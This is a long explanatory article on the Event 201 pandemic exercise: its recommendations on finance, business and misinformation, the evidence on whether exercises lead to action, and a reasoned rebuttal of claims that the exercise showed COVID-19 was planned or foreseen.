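The current Ebola epidemic suggests that the goal is still distant, at least for diseases that attract less money than COVID-19. Uganda announced its outbreak in May 2026. In late November, WHO was still calling for faster clinical trials of candidate vaccines and treatments, according to Xinhua.

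Public investment has moved in different directions in the United States and the European Union. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind two of the most widely used COVID-19 vaccines. The European Union created an agency for medical countermeasures, HERA, in 2021. HERA official Pierre Delsaux called it "the child of the COVID crisis" in Bio.News' *Public health preparedness relies on policy and partnership*, because member states had acted separately when they needed to coordinate.

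### Business lobbying and emergency finance

The hosts thought that companies did little about pandemics because they underestimated the risk. Their fifth recommendation called for tools to show companies what a pandemic could cost them, and for business leaders to lobby governments for more preparedness funding. From 2020, large companies saw those costs firsthand in the COVID-19 pandemic.

Business groups became more active. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told a WHO hearing that preparedness would succeed only if it included the private sector (*U.S. Chamber Comments on the WHO Pandemic Instrument*, 2022). But the hosts had wanted businesses to campaign for public spending, which is harder than asking for a role. Senior US business leaders later agreed at a Brown Pandemic Center roundtable that tools developed during COVID-19 were at risk of being lost.

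The sixth recommendation was for the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and other lenders to make more money available in a pandemic, with fewer limits on its use. The hosts also wanted these lenders to identify the parts of the banking system and the economy that were too essential to fail. The hosts expected much of the economic harm to come from "counterproductive behavior", such as disrupting trade. This view is rather narrow, because people who reasonably stay at home to avoid a deadly infection also damage the economy.

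Rich countries could borrow heavily in 2020, but poorer ones had fewer ways to raise money. The World Bank's pandemic insurance scheme paid out about $196 million to 64 countries in April 2020, and the Bank did not renew it. In August 2021 the IMF created $650 billion in reserve assets for its members, but distributed them according to each country's share in the fund, so low-income countries received only about $21 billion. In the Event 201 scenario, poorer countries needed $400 billion for their health systems alone.

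The main new institution is the Pandemic Fund, which dates from 30 June 2022. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Unleashing the Potential of the Private Sector for the Pandemic Fund* describes its purpose as helping low- and middle-income countries fill gaps in preparedness. The fund began with less than $2 billion, while WHO and the World Bank had estimated the shortfall in international funding at about $10 billion a year. It pays mainly for preparation, so it is not the large emergency reserve the hosts had called for.

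Meanwhile, aid is shrinking. *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that experts expect development banks to become the main external source of health funding, and that campaigners fear loans will replace grants on largely undisclosed terms. Countries that already borrow to run their clinics will find it harder to borrow in the next emergency.

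### The dispute over suppressing false messages

Most of the seventh recommendation is about supplying good information. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners wanted health agencies to be able to "flood media with fast, accurate, and consistent information", and employers and faith leaders to pass it on. In the last sentence, which is the controversial part, they called on media companies to ensure that "authoritative messages are prioritized and that false messages are suppressed", including by technical means.

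Social media companies soon did much of this. Facebook announced on 30 January 2020 that it would remove false claims about the virus that health authorities had flagged. There is no evidence that it was following the hosts' advice, and it had already been restricting vaccine misinformation since March 2019. YouTube and Twitter adopted similar rules.

Critics object that such rules let officials and a few companies decide what is false while scientists are still investigating. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made, and in May it stopped, as the debate about the virus's origin reopened. US health authorities also changed their advice on masks, discouraging the public from wearing them until April 2020 and then recommending them. If platforms had suppressed everything that contradicted the authorities, they would have suppressed people who were right about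 masks.

There is also a constitutional objection. The government may not coerce American companies into removing lawful speech, though the companies may choose what they publish. Two states and several social media users sued the Biden administration on this ground. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether officials had acted unconstitutionally. Two months later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, told Congress that officials had pressed the company to remove COVID-19 content and that it should have resisted more firmly.

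Defenders of the rules reply that false information can kill. Hundreds of people in Iran died in early 2020 after drinking methanol, many because they believed that alcohol protected against the virus. In a fast epidemic, a correction may come too late. Misinformation can also weaken trust in science generally, as one speaker warned in Health Policy Watch's *World Resilience Summit Galvanises Public-Private Solutions to Feed Into Pandemic Accord Negotiations*. And platforms already decide what people see by ranking posts, so they aren't neutral even if they remove nothing.

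This reply is convincing for claims like the one about alcohol, where the evidence is clear and the danger is immediate. It is much weaker for a question like the origin of the virus, where removing posts protected hardly anyone and probably lost the platforms and health authorities some trust. The hosts did not distinguish between these cases, and they did not say who would judge a message false or how anyone could appeal.

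The large American platforms have since moved away from suppression. Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 misinformation policy in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users. YouTube said in September 2025 that it would offer creators banned under its old COVID-19 rules a way to return.

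### Whether exercises lead to action

Researchers have studied what happens after exercises like Event 201, mostly by reading reports. Copper, Mayigane and colleagues (2020), in *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*, looked at 117 exercises that WHO supported between 2016 and 2019 and 63 reviews of responses to real events. They had reports for only 56 of the exercises, including 36 with a tabletop discussion, and for 42 of the reviews. The reports described many gaps, such as unclear lines of command and poor isolation of patients. But the researchers, who worked at WHO, called the implementation of recommendations a longstanding challenge and had no data to measure the exercises' effect. Their sample was also skewed toward Africa, where more than half of the exercises took place, and left out countries that ran their own without WHO's help.

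Utheim, Gawad and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing public health preparedness and response in the European Union*, came closer to testing whether anyone acts on the results of exercises. They collected the reports of 17 exercises and two reviews that the European Commission organised between 2005 and 2018, and compared the 357 recommendations in them with ten early lessons that the Commission drew from COVID-19. Eight of the ten lessons were already in the reports, including the need for stronger supply chains and a better approach to misinformation. Only six of the 19 reports stated who was responsible for following up each recommendation, and none included or led to an action plan.

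The figure of eight out of ten is a little less impressive than it sounds, partly because one of the lessons is that preparedness needs constant investment, which almost any exercise would conclude. The team also worked from documents alone and used its own judgement to match old recommendations to new lessons. Its evidence on follow-up is stronger, because it is easy to check whether a report assigns responsibility. Some of the recommendations eventually led to change, though the team believes the pandemic itself triggered or sped up much of it.

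Another common criticism is that the exercises rehearsed the wrong disease. Citing initial research but no count, Rietveld and colleagues write that national pandemic exercises before 2020 focused largely on influenza, and that this may have left officials less prepared for other viruses. The two reviews suggest that health exercises in general did not have this focus. Only three of the 56 exercises in the WHO sample used avian influenza, and the most common scenario was an invented infectious disease. Pandemic influenza features in five of the 19 events in the EU list. The criticism may well hold for the national pandemic exercises of richer countries, which neither review covers.

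Choosing the right disease for an exercise was not enough. Britain had held exercises on coronaviruses, yet its government based its early response to COVID-19 on plans for influenza. In the Netherlands, health workers who took part in an influenza exercise in 2019 told a journalist in 2020 that it did not compare to the real pandemic. The exercise had concentrated on communication and management and gave little attention to the hard choices that hospitals later faced.

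Utheim and colleagues propose that whoever commissions an exercise should first assign a unit with real authority to follow up the results. Event 201 had no such unit. The hosts named organisations that ought to help, such as WHO and the international airline association, but set no deadlines and had no power over the governments and companies they addressed.

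## Claims that the exercise showed COVID-19 was planned or known in advance

People who find Event 201 suspicious make two different accusations, often in the same sentence. The foreknowledge claim is that the organisers knew of COVID-19 before anyone reported it publicly and based their scenario on that knowledge. The planning claim is that they caused the pandemic, or rehearsed one that somebody had planned. Proof of foreknowledge would not prove planning, because a person could learn of an outbreak without having started it, for instance through a contact in a Chinese hospital.

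### How the claims spread

An early version of the claim appeared on 24 January 2020, the day after China locked down Wuhan, when the conspiracy website InfoWars ran a headline saying that the Gates Foundation and others had "predicted" up to 65 million coronavirus deaths. InfoWars also said that the foundation had funded the owner of a patent on the virus. FactCheck.org examined both statements in *New Coronavirus Wasn't 'Predicted' In Simulation*. The patent belongs to the Pirbright Institute, a British centre for livestock diseases, and covers a weakened virus that might serve as a vaccine for chickens. The foundation gives Pirbright money, but according to the institute none of it paid for the patented work.

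In the 75-minute film *Plandemic: Indoctornation*, released on 18 August 2020, Mikki Willis used the exercise to argue that Bill Gates "knew it was coming" and that Anthony Fauci, a leading US government scientist, had known since January 2017. *Fact-checking 'Plandemic 2'* (Funke, 2020) traced the claim about Fauci to a talk in which he said that the Trump administration would face "a surprise outbreak". Five weeks after the film's release, the rapper Pitbull told the podcast Drink Champs that the exercise was "a complete rehearsal". *Recycled claim is still false* (Settles, 2022) reported that he got the exercise's date wrong by ten days and that the clip circulated again in August 2022.

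In a December 2021 interview, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then a campaigner against vaccines and now the US health secretary, presented the exercise as evidence that officials knew about the pandemic in advance, according to Science Feedback's *Event 201 isn't evidence that authorities knew or planned the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). The film *Died Suddenly*, released in November 2022, alleged that vaccines were killing young adults as part of a plot to control the population. *False* (Muller-Heyndyk, 2022) reports that the film treated the exercise as a "prophecy".

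In August 2022 Igor Kirillov, the general in charge of Russia's defences against chemical and biological weapons, cited Event 201 at a briefing and suggested that the United States had helped to cause the pandemic. In 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, who runs a Russian state investment fund, accused Gates of having worked on a pandemic simulation with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The state broadcaster RT repeated the accusation in *Pandemic simulation, vaccine gatekeeping, and STIs* (2026) and added a reference to Event 201. The best-known Chinese accusation did not rely on the exercise. In March 2020 Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, suggested that the US Army had brought the virus to Wuhan, where the Military World Games had opened on 18 October 2019, the same day as Event 201.

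Many Americans believed early on that the pandemic was planned. *Why do people believe COVID-19 conspiracy theories?* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2020) reports a mid-March 2020 survey of 2,023 adults, in which 31% agreed that powerful people had purposely created and released the virus as part of a conspiracy. In June 2020 the Pew Research Center asked 9,654 American adults about the theory that powerful people intentionally planned the outbreak. 71% had heard of the theory, and 25% of all adults thought it was true (5% definitely, 20% probably). The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that belief had fallen, because the wording differed and people tend to agree with statements in surveys. Neither question was about Event 201.

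Later polls have more often asked whether the virus came from a laboratory. In an early 2023 YouGov poll for The Economist, about two-thirds of Americans thought the virus definitely or probably came from a laboratory in China. This is little evidence that they believed the pandemic was planned, since a laboratory leak can be an accident.

### How surprising the timing was

The virus may already have been spreading on the day of the exercise. Pekar and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2021 that the first infection in Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, occurred between mid-October and mid-November 2019. This timing is the strongest point in favor of the foreknowledge claim, because it means there could already have been infections to know about.

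But the hosts had announced the exercise on 21 August, about eight weeks before the start of that range, so knowledge of the outbreak can't explain why they chose the date. The announcement alone doesn't rule out a last-minute switch to a coronavirus, but the model of the fictional virus is dated 11 October, still slightly before the earliest infection in Pekar's range.

Fact-checkers disagree on whether the timing was a coincidence. Full Fact's *Event 201 didn't predict the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) says it was "neither coincidence nor conspiracy", because experts expected a pandemic and held exercises for that reason. This explains why there were so many exercises, but not why one took place a few weeks before the first known cases. That timing was a coincidence, as Science Feedback says, and its probability can be estimated.

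Suppose that exercises take place at an average rate of r per year, and that an outbreak begins at a time unrelated to any of them. The chance that at least one exercise falls within the t years before the outbreak is then

1 − exp(−rt).

Event 201 took place 74 days before China reported the Wuhan cases, so a three-month window (t = 0.25 years) is about right. The answer depends heavily on which exercises count.

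| Exercises counted | Rate per year | Chance of at least one in the three months before an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| The Center's coronavirus tabletops: 1 in 2001–2019 | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| The Center's four best-known tabletops, 2001–2019 | 0.21 | 5% |
| One in ten of the 117 exercises WHO supported in 2016–2019 | 2.9 | 52% |
| All 117 | 29 | Over 99.9% |

The third row is based on a guess that one in ten WHO-supported exercises would have looked suspicious afterwards. The table also leaves out the many exercises that countries ran by themselves, and including them would raise the chance.

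The first row makes the coincidence look most remarkable, but it uses details that people picked out only after they knew what had happened. If an influenza pandemic had started in China that autumn, people would have suspected Crimson Contagion, which had ended in August and had exactly that scenario. A fair count has to include every exercise that somebody would have called a rehearsal if the matching disease had appeared.

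Even with the figure in the first row, the planning claim remains unlikely. Before hearing of Event 201, someone might put the odds that its hosts were planning a pandemic at 1 in 10,000 and be sure that planners would hold a public exercise just beforehand. A coincidence with a 1.3% chance of happening innocently would multiply those odds by about 76, to roughly 1 in 130. The figure in the third row would raise them to about 1 in 5,000. Both starting assumptions are very generous to the claim. People planning a mass killing would have an obvious reason not to publicize such an exercise with a press release and an online video.

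### The coronavirus, the guests and the vaccines

Coronaviruses were a known danger before the exercise, although the choice of one looks more damning than the date because most official planning was for influenza. SARS had killed 774 people and MERS about a third of its known patients. The Center had also used an invented coronavirus in a written scenario published in 2017, two years before anyone could have known of COVID-19.

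The fictional virus also had no features that would have required inside information. It started on Brazilian pig farms and was far deadlier than the real one. Someone who believes the claim could reply that people with inside knowledge would have disguised the virus. This is possible, but if the differences can be explained as disguise, the similarities can't count as evidence either, because any scenario would have fit the claim.

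George Gao and Avril Haines attract suspicion because, as China's disease control chief and a former CIA deputy director, they were the two players most likely to hear of a secret outbreak in China. According to press accounts, Gao learned of the Wuhan cases at the end of December from messages circulating online. Haines left the government in January 2017 and returned in 2021 as director of national intelligence. That August, her office published an assessment that Chinese officials had not known of the virus before the outbreak emerged. Because Haines headed the office, the assessment is not independent evidence that she had no advance knowledge. But the suspicion rests only on the jobs she and Gao had held, which also explain why the organisers invited them.

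The Gates Foundation had interests in vaccines. Gates helped to launch the vaccine coalition CEPI in January 2017 (Solomon, 2017, *Bill Gates Is Helping to Launch a Global Coalition to 'Outsmart Epidemics'*). In September 2019, a month before the exercise, the foundation bought $55 million of shares in BioNTech, the German company that later developed a COVID-19 vaccine with Pfizer. The shares rose greatly, but the purchase was meant to support work on HIV and tuberculosis, and the foundation must use its gains for charity. An interest in vaccines is not evidence that anyone acted on it, and many drug companies and investors had a more direct interest.

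The newsletter writer sayerji makes a more careful version of this argument in *The Epstein Files Illuminate a 20-Year Architecture Behind Pandemics*. Sayerji accepts that Event 201 did not cause COVID-19, but lists vaccine funds, coronavirus patents, pandemic insurance and simulations that existed before 2020, and argues that coincidence alone cannot explain so many of them. Most of them, however, had a common cause in SARS, MERS and the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, which prompted a great deal of spending on preparedness, and the exercise was part of the same response.

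One of the article's own examples counts against its argument. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds, which paid investors interest above 11% on the riskier portion for as long as no qualifying pandemic occurred. Investors lost their principal when COVID-19 triggered the bonds, as sayerji notes, so they had a strong financial reason to hope that there would be no pandemic. It is reasonable to ask whether private donors have too much influence over public health, but the answer does not depend on what anybody knew in October 2019.

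### "We didn't simulate this"

Critics also point to Gates telling the BBC on 12 April 2020 that "we didn't simulate this, we didn't practice", as quoted in Digital Trends' *Bill Gates says coronavirus has left the world 'in uncharted territory'*. He was referring to both health and economic policy. His foundation had co-hosted a simulation of a coronavirus pandemic six months earlier. Haering (2020), in *Bill Gates pretends that Event 201 never happened*, asked why he was denying it.

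Gates was talking about whether countries had thought about tests, intensive care beds and ventilators. That October, he similarly said that "germ games" to simulate what governments would need to do had not taken place, as quoted by Stanford Medicine (2020). He probably meant that governments had not practised, but this was also wrong. Crimson Contagion had tested the US government, and Britain's Exercise Cygnus in 2016 had involved more than 950 people, according to *Fact Check* (2026) from the Indonesian news magazine Tempo.

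Haering is right that the remark was false as Gates made it, but it is hard to see what it could have concealed, since anyone could watch the exercise online. Gates had also been calling for such exercises for years. CBS News' *Bill Gates warned of a deadly pandemic for years* quotes a lecture in which he asked for "simulations and other preparedness exercises".

### What evidence would support the claims

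The most useful records for testing the claim of foreknowledge would be the Center's drafts and emails from 2018 and 2019, which should show when and why its staff chose a coronavirus. A sudden, unexplained switch from another disease in September or October 2019 would be suspicious. So would a message from that period about unusual pneumonia in Wuhan, or a scenario that included a feature of COVID-19 nobody could have guessed from SARS, such as loss of smell. The claim that the pandemic was planned needs much more evidence, because it requires that someone had the virus, or knew who had it, and intended its release. Nobody has produced evidence of foreknowledge or planning.

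The origin of the virus is a separate question that remains open. In July 2026 Senator Rand Paul was still investigating it and had subpoenaed Fauci to testify (Neergaard and Swenson, 2026). If the virus escaped from a Wuhan laboratory by accident, nobody planned the pandemic, and the accident would not show that anyone in New York knew of it. Some early rebuttals confused the two questions. Funke answered the *Plandemic* sequel partly by stating that the virus "could not have been created in a lab", which the evidence could not establish. Readers who later learned that the question was open had some reason to distrust the rest of the article, even though it was right about Event 201.

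### The 2017 email

The claims returned in early 2026. On 30 January, the US Justice Department released more than three million pages from its investigations of Epstein, and social media users found an email that mentioned a pandemic simulation. Tempo located it in two of the department's files, EFTA02381427 and EFTA02657725. Its subject line is "bgc3 Deliverables and Scope". bgC3 was the name of Gates's private office, which is now called Gates Ventures.

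Someone whose name the department redacted sent the email to Gates and Larry Cohen at 5:31 pm on 3 March 2017. Cohen was Gates's chief of staff, according to Fortune (2026). The email proposed five pieces of work, mostly on health in the United States and on neurotechnology. The fifth was "follow-up recommendations and/or technical specifications for strain pandemic simulation". The email was forwarded to Epstein at 10:33 pm, and he answered "ok" five minutes later. RT's article says Gates outlined this work and brainstormed it with Epstein, but in Tempo's account Gates was one of the recipients, and no reply from him appears.

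Fact Crescendo's *No evidence from the Epstein files* reports that a search of the same database found nothing relevant. Tempo is more convincing on this point because it gives file numbers and times, and IBTimes UK's *Epstein Connected to Pandemic Planning* describes an email with the same contents. Fact Crescendo searched for its keywords together with the name "Bill Gates", so it may have missed documents with redacted names.

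Tempo makes a different mistake by quoting Gates's statement to Australian television that the email "was never sent" as if he were denying this correspondence. Fact Crescendo's fuller quotation shows that he was talking about an email Epstein had written to himself, one of the 2013 drafts containing personal allegations.

In the phrase "strain pandemic simulation", "strain" may be the name of an exercise rather than a reference to a strain of virus. Epstein Exposed's *EFTA02365490* reproduces a draft workplan from a week earlier, which covers similar subjects and promises a digital platform for "the Strain simulation exercise". The capital letter suggests that Strain was a name, and "follow-up" suggests that the exercise had already taken place.

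Neither email's published text mentions the Center, the World Economic Forum's part in an exercise, or a coronavirus. The March email was also sent more than two and a half years before Event 201, probably well before preparation for it began. Gates had publicly recommended simulations two weeks before that email, in a speech at the Munich Security Conference transcribed by the United Nations (2023). The email does show that someone was still passing his office's business to Epstein in 2017, which is a fair reason to criticise how that office worked.

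Seven people who say that COVID-19 vaccines injured them are suing Gates, the former prime minister Mark Rutte, Pfizer's chief executive and others in a Dutch court. Drimble's *Coronacritici tegenover Mark Rutte, Bill Gates en Pfizer in een omstreden rechtszaak* (2026) reports that the vaccine was called a "bioweapon" at the hearing in Leeuwarden on 22 October 2026. The newspaper De Telegraaf, quoted in Catholic Medicine's *Judge Rules Bill Gates Must Face Vaccine-Injured in Netherlands Court*, said Gates was summoned because of his foundation's work against the pandemic.

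It is unclear whether the plaintiffs rely on Event 201. According to Nieuws.nl's *Tussen december en februari vonnis over claim vaccinatieschade* (2026), the court must decide whether the Dutch state and the other defendants misled people about vaccination, and it will rule on 9 December at the earliest and possibly not until late February. A ruling against Gates on that question would not show that he knew of the virus in 2019.

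### SPARS and Catastrophic Contagion

Similar accusations have followed two of the Center's other scenarios. One of them, SPARS (St. Paul Acute Respiratory Syndrome), is a 2017 written scenario about an invented coronavirus, intended for people who communicate with the public during an epidemic. Nobody acted it out. The disease appears in St. Paul, Minnesota, in 2025 and spreads around the world, with a fatality rate of 0.6% among known cases and a higher rate among children. The overall rate is much closer to COVID-19's than the one in Event 201, although the Center published SPARS two years earlier.

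In January 2024, an Instagram video presented the Johns Hopkins SPARS report as proof that "they already have the pandemic planned", according to Science Feedback's *Johns Hopkins report on the 2025 SPARS pandemic*. The SPARS report opens with a notice that the scenario is hypothetical.

Catastrophic Contagion was a tabletop exercise that the Center held with WHO and the Gates Foundation on 23 October 2022. Current and former health ministers and other officials discussed a fictional outbreak of a new enterovirus, a relative of the polio virus, that starts in South America in 2025 and mainly affects children and young adults. Two months later Clayton and Natali Morris, who host the YouTube channel Redacted, said that Gates and WHO had "announced when we will see the next pandemic" and advised viewers to plan their trips around it. Science Feedback's *Simulation exercises such as "Catastrophic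 Contagion" are a normal part of pandemic preparedness* (2023) traces their claim to the reasoning that, because Event 201 had come just before a pandemic, the next exercise must be a warning too.

These claims included a date, unlike those about Event 201. No coronavirus pandemic began in St. Paul in 2025, and no new enterovirus spread around the world from South America.
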